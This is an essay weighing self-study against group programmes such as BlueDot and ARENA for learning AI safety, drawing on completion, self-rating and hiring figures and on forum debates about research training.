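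Jones reported that 67% of participants attended session 8 of BlueDot's June 2024 course, down from 71% in March, perhaps because BlueDot had added a week. Half submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. Judges rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, so 28% of all participants produced one. Attendance during the project weeks also improved, and Jones thinks this may be because BlueDot kept people in the same group, gave them templates and set more explicit goals and check-ins. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which helped. A solo learner can use the templates and set weekly goals, though probably with less pressure to meet them.

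The newest figure is the least informative. BlueDot claims on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted them. Selection effects, meaning differences caused by who got in rather than by the teaching, could also be large. Before applying to AGI Strategy, people are supposed to ask themselves whether they will act on it fully within six months. Many people picked for their readiness to move quickly will probably do so even if the discussions add nothing.

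### One syllabus for most newcomers

If most newcomers start with the same course, they may come to think alike. A note on AISafety.info for people taking the AI Safety Fundamentals courses advises them to explore other views "to help avoid homogeneity in the field". This concern is more pressing now that BlueDot has grown so much. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026.

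However, AISafety.info's suggested remedy is weak. The site recommends Holden Karnofsky's blog series *The Most Important Century*, but AGI Strategy already has two core readings by him.

The current syllabuses do include some disagreement. AGI Strategy pairs a proposal called "AI 2040: Plan A" with critiques by Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo. In the governance course, participants do an exercise in making the best case for a view they disagree with, and the core readings include Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". This only partly answers the worry. Ngo designed the curriculum of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, so his critique comes from within the field. AGI Strategy participants get a good debate about what to do about advanced AI, but apparently much less about whether the danger is as serious as the course assumes.

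A cohort's voting activity brings out disagreements that a solo reader might never notice, but groups can also settle on shared assumptions. Some 2024 participants and a facilitator complained that the governance discussion was too centred on the United States, or that it led people to assume Russia was a bad actor. Someone who studies the BlueDot syllabus alone avoids the pressure to agree, but reads the same authors with nobody to object. Both kinds of learner would benefit from adding a resource with a different starting point. The self-study page lists several, such as Hendrycks's textbook, which starts from older disciplines.

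## Whether studying alone is enough

Studying alone is enough for most people who want to understand AI safety, if they keep going. It is less likely to be enough for someone who wants to do research, and nobody has published figures on how it affects the chance of getting a job. Most of the evidence is about ARENA, because people do the same exercises alone and in its London bootcamp, so the evidence applies better to engineers than to people going into policy.

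### Finishing the material

Most people who start a free online course don't finish it. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers six years of Harvard and MIT online courses. In 2017–18, about 3% of all participants completed their course, compared with 46% of those on the paid certificate track. Much of that gap probably reflects who chooses to pay, since many of the others only wanted to browse. So 3% is too pessimistic for someone who has decided to learn AI safety, though more than half of those who paid didn't finish either.

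Prompting online students to plan their studying made them more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise completion, according to trials with about 250,000 students in 247 courses (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*). *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?* (Patterson, 2018) tested software that let students in an open course limit their time on distracting websites in advance. Students who had this software were 40% more likely to finish than the control group. That is only one course, but it suggests that people studying alone need a commitment that still holds after the first few weeks, such as the deposit that AI Safety Montréal charges.

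ARENA publishes its exercises partly because it has to turn away so many applicants, and it tells people studying independently that it doesn't expect them to keep up with the bootcamp. James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, wrote that people generally struggle to work through the material by themselves. He was replying to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a forum post criticising the programme's format.

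Of the 27 people who started ARENA's summer 2026 round in London, 26 finished, according to ARENA's report. But ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants, and it provided housing and meals so that they could concentrate on the course. One participant wrote that the main benefit to their learning was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speeding it up. Another, quoted in ARENA's report on its spring 2025 round, had tried the material at home first and was losing momentum after a week.

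Zhang (2026), however, describes in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* completing it alone that autumn, with frequent help from Lang's guide. Zhang is a software engineer who had studied some machine learning before GPT-2 came out in 2019, and rated the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment. Zhang's only complaints were that the order of the sections was sometimes confusing and that studying alone can be isolating. This account shows that finishing alone is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common, because people who give up partway rarely write about it.

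People who study alone should expect to be slow. Lang explains that pair programmers take turns, which makes long days of concentrated work bearable. When one gets stuck, the other often knows how to go on, and if neither does, they can ask a teaching assistant. ARENA's summer 2026 participants guessed they would need 9.6 weeks alone. ARENA compares this with the bootcamp's five weeks, but the guesses cover only the four taught weeks, not the final project week. By that estimate, working alone takes about 2.4 times as long, not twice. At eight hours a week, the software engineer's study plan would then take 26 to 34 weeks rather than 22 to 29.

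### Understanding it

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the bootcamp, and to guess how many weeks each part would have taken them to learn alone. The table gives the averages for two rounds a year apart.

| Taught week | Self-rating, spring 2025 | Self-rating, summer 2026 | Guessed weeks alone (2025, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.8 to 8.4 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.2, 2.6 |
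| Transformers and interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.1, 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 2.7, 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.9 to 7.5 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3, 1.3 |

These ratings can't show that the bootcamp teaches better than solo study. ARENA has no comparison group and gives no test at the end, and people fill in the second survey on the last day, when they are probably feeling good about the course. A significant minority of the 2026 group also said they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would make their progress look larger than it was. Participants rated themselves 7.6 on average at building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but only 6.0 at reinforcement learning as a whole, so they may have learned the exercises better than the subject.

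Participants' guesses about how long the material would have taken them alone are more useful for deciding where to get help. They thought the evaluations week would have taken only a little longer, and ARENA agrees that people could have learned much of it on their own. In 2026, participants guessed that reinforcement learning would have been the slowest part to learn alone. A solo learner with one knowledgeable friend could best use that friend's help on reinforcement learning and do the evaluations chapter alone.

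A fast group course also has drawbacks. Several participants in summer 2026 got through only about half of the interpretability material. deco, a software engineer who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about changing careers, first attended ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford. deco was often the weaker partner in a pair, and found that having someone demonstrate a concept was worth twice as much as struggling with it alone. But deco still had gaps in PyTorch and linear algebra afterwards, so deco slowly reworked ARENA's fundamentals alone, with flashcards and videos. For someone with gaps like these, the slower pace of studying alone is an advantage.

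### What an AI tutor can replace

Someone studying alone in 2026 can ask an AI model for help at any hour. Zhang, for example, began learning interpretability with an AI tutor. How much that helps depends partly on the learner, since someone who lets the tutor write the solutions to ARENA's exercises misses the practice the exercises are meant to give.

The design of the tutor probably matters too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (2026) describes research in which AI tutoring improved learning by imitating good human instructors, so the finding may not apply to a general chatbot that simply gives the answer.

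AI models improved enormously between spring 2025 and summer 2026, yet ARENA participants' guess at how long they would need alone went from 9.3 weeks to 9.6. This is a rough check, since the figures are only guesses and ARENA added material in between, but they show no sign that AI has closed the gap between studying alone and taking the course. An AI tutor can explain a shape error at midnight, but it is much less likely than other people to make someone feel bad about skipping a week, and it can't introduce them to a colleague.

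### Learning to do research

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the bootcamp teaches the wrong thing because its exercises are small and self-contained, with a correct answer and ready-made tests for learners' code. Researchers have to choose the experiment, set up the machines and interpret ambiguous results. The writer, who took ARENA and later taught on it before becoming a research manager at MATS, wants applicants to know the notebooks before they arrive and then do four one-week projects. An optional week beforehand would cover practical skills such as estimating how much computing power an experiment needs.

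An ARENA graduate who had since completed MATS largely agreed. They wrote that most of the really valuable content would fit into a week, and that solving the exercises hadn't done much for their research. They thought coding agents could now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. They most valued ARENA for the confidence it gave them to pursue research, the validation of getting in and the people they met.

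The Anthropic Residency (Anthropic, 2026) is a paid research programme for experienced technical people that doesn't require a background in machine learning. Residents get a mentor and time for self-study. Anthropic considers the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly important. However, the programme is for professors, founders and senior engineers, who have often spent years developing that judgement, so a recent graduate can't assume that the same route will work for them.

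Hindmarch accepted that research sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material. But he objected that few would qualify, because people struggle to learn it alone, and that the field already has many research programmes and fewer that teach the skills. Another commenter calculated that someone doing one notebook a fortnight would need most of a year to get in. The writer replied that people can get most of the value without finishing whole notebooks, and described helping ARENA participants with notebooks after only skimming the beginning.

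Nobody has compared the two formats directly, and both the writer and Hindmarch said the difference would be hard to measure. But they disagree less than the post's title suggests, since neither thinks the notebooks alone make someone a researcher. That is another reason for a solo learner not to aim to finish all of ARENA. The exercises are the easiest part of the bootcamp to reproduce at home. Finding someone who will point out that an experiment is badly designed is much harder, and is worth more effort than the last ten exercise sets.

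### Getting hired

The proposal also claims that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programmes. The writer noted that many participants had already done AI safety research, and at least four people had gone from the much shorter ARBOx to selective fellowships. When Hindmarch questioned this, the writer conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word and said those four would probably have had a good chance of getting in anyway.

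That is a selection effect. A strong solo learner loses little by not attending ARENA if it mostly picks people who would have succeeded anyway, but loses a lot, however good they are, if employers and fellowships care about seeing ARENA on a CV.

The best evidence on this is an unpublished comparison by ARENA. Hindmarch wrote that the team had looked at applicants on the margin of acceptance and found that attending had an effect. Applicants just above and just below the line should be similar, so the finding counts against the idea that ARENA's results come entirely from selection. But he gave no numbers, and he acknowledged that the effect could come from signalling as well as from teaching.

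A member of the ARBOx team thought the signalling explanation was incomplete at best. ARBOx participants agreed strongly, at 9.15 out of 10 on average, that the programme had helped them develop technical skills, and agreed much less with statements about signalling. But participants can't see what an admissions panel noticed, so they can judge what they learned better than they can judge the programme's value as a signal.

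ARENA's published job figures don't settle the question either. At the end of the summer 2026 round, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety positions lined up, but all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which resulted directly from being at ARENA. In spring 2025, eight of 28 had positions, and most of those offers also came before the bootcamp. ARENA's call for applicants lists Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone, but doesn't include how many went to each or what happened to the people ARENA rejected.

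A survey of MATS alumni suggests what someone studying alone would need to get elsewhere. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 respondents said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their CV, 24 said it gave them professional connections and 21 said it led to a reference from their mentor. The survey probably over-represents alumni who stayed involved, and MATS offers mentored research rather than a syllabus. Still, published material can provide only the first of these benefits. A good public project can partly make up for not having the programme on a CV, and may persuade a researcher to get in touch, but a reference has to come from someone who has seen the person work.

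### When to stop reading and start a project

Current advice favours starting early. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected suggestions, mostly from one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference held that September. In short, the advice is "Do things. Ideally with other people," because newcomers need to update their views quickly, and to do that they must first have some. Madeleine L presents these suggestions as possibilities to test rather than as facts, which is fair given how informal the sources are.

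The engineer following the study plan could start a small first project right after the trial stage, about four weeks in. One commenter on the ARENA proposal thought that learners with only a week would need projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals, or they would feel lost. That size also suits someone working alone. A goal like "test whether this published result holds on a smaller model" is concrete enough, but "explore deception" is too vague.

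A weekend hackathon is even smaller, and it solves the problem of finding other people. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) ran from 6 to 8 November, online and in person. It was open to anyone, the sign-up form had an option for people with no AI safety experience, and each project ended in a written report. A first report written in a weekend is unlikely to be good research, but other people can criticise it, and it shows the learner which exercises to do next.

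Applying to a programme can teach you something even if nothing comes of it. While applying to SPAR, a three-month research programme, deco noticed a lack of enthusiasm for reading and writing papers and concluded that engineering was a better fit. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* links to separate reviews of careers in technical research, governance and security, as well as free advice and job listings. It is worth an evening before you commit to a long plan for any one of these careers.

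Someone who keeps postponing their first project probably needs a group more than a better reading list. A group can fit around a job. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time technical programme for people who can't leave their work, studies or families for months at a time.
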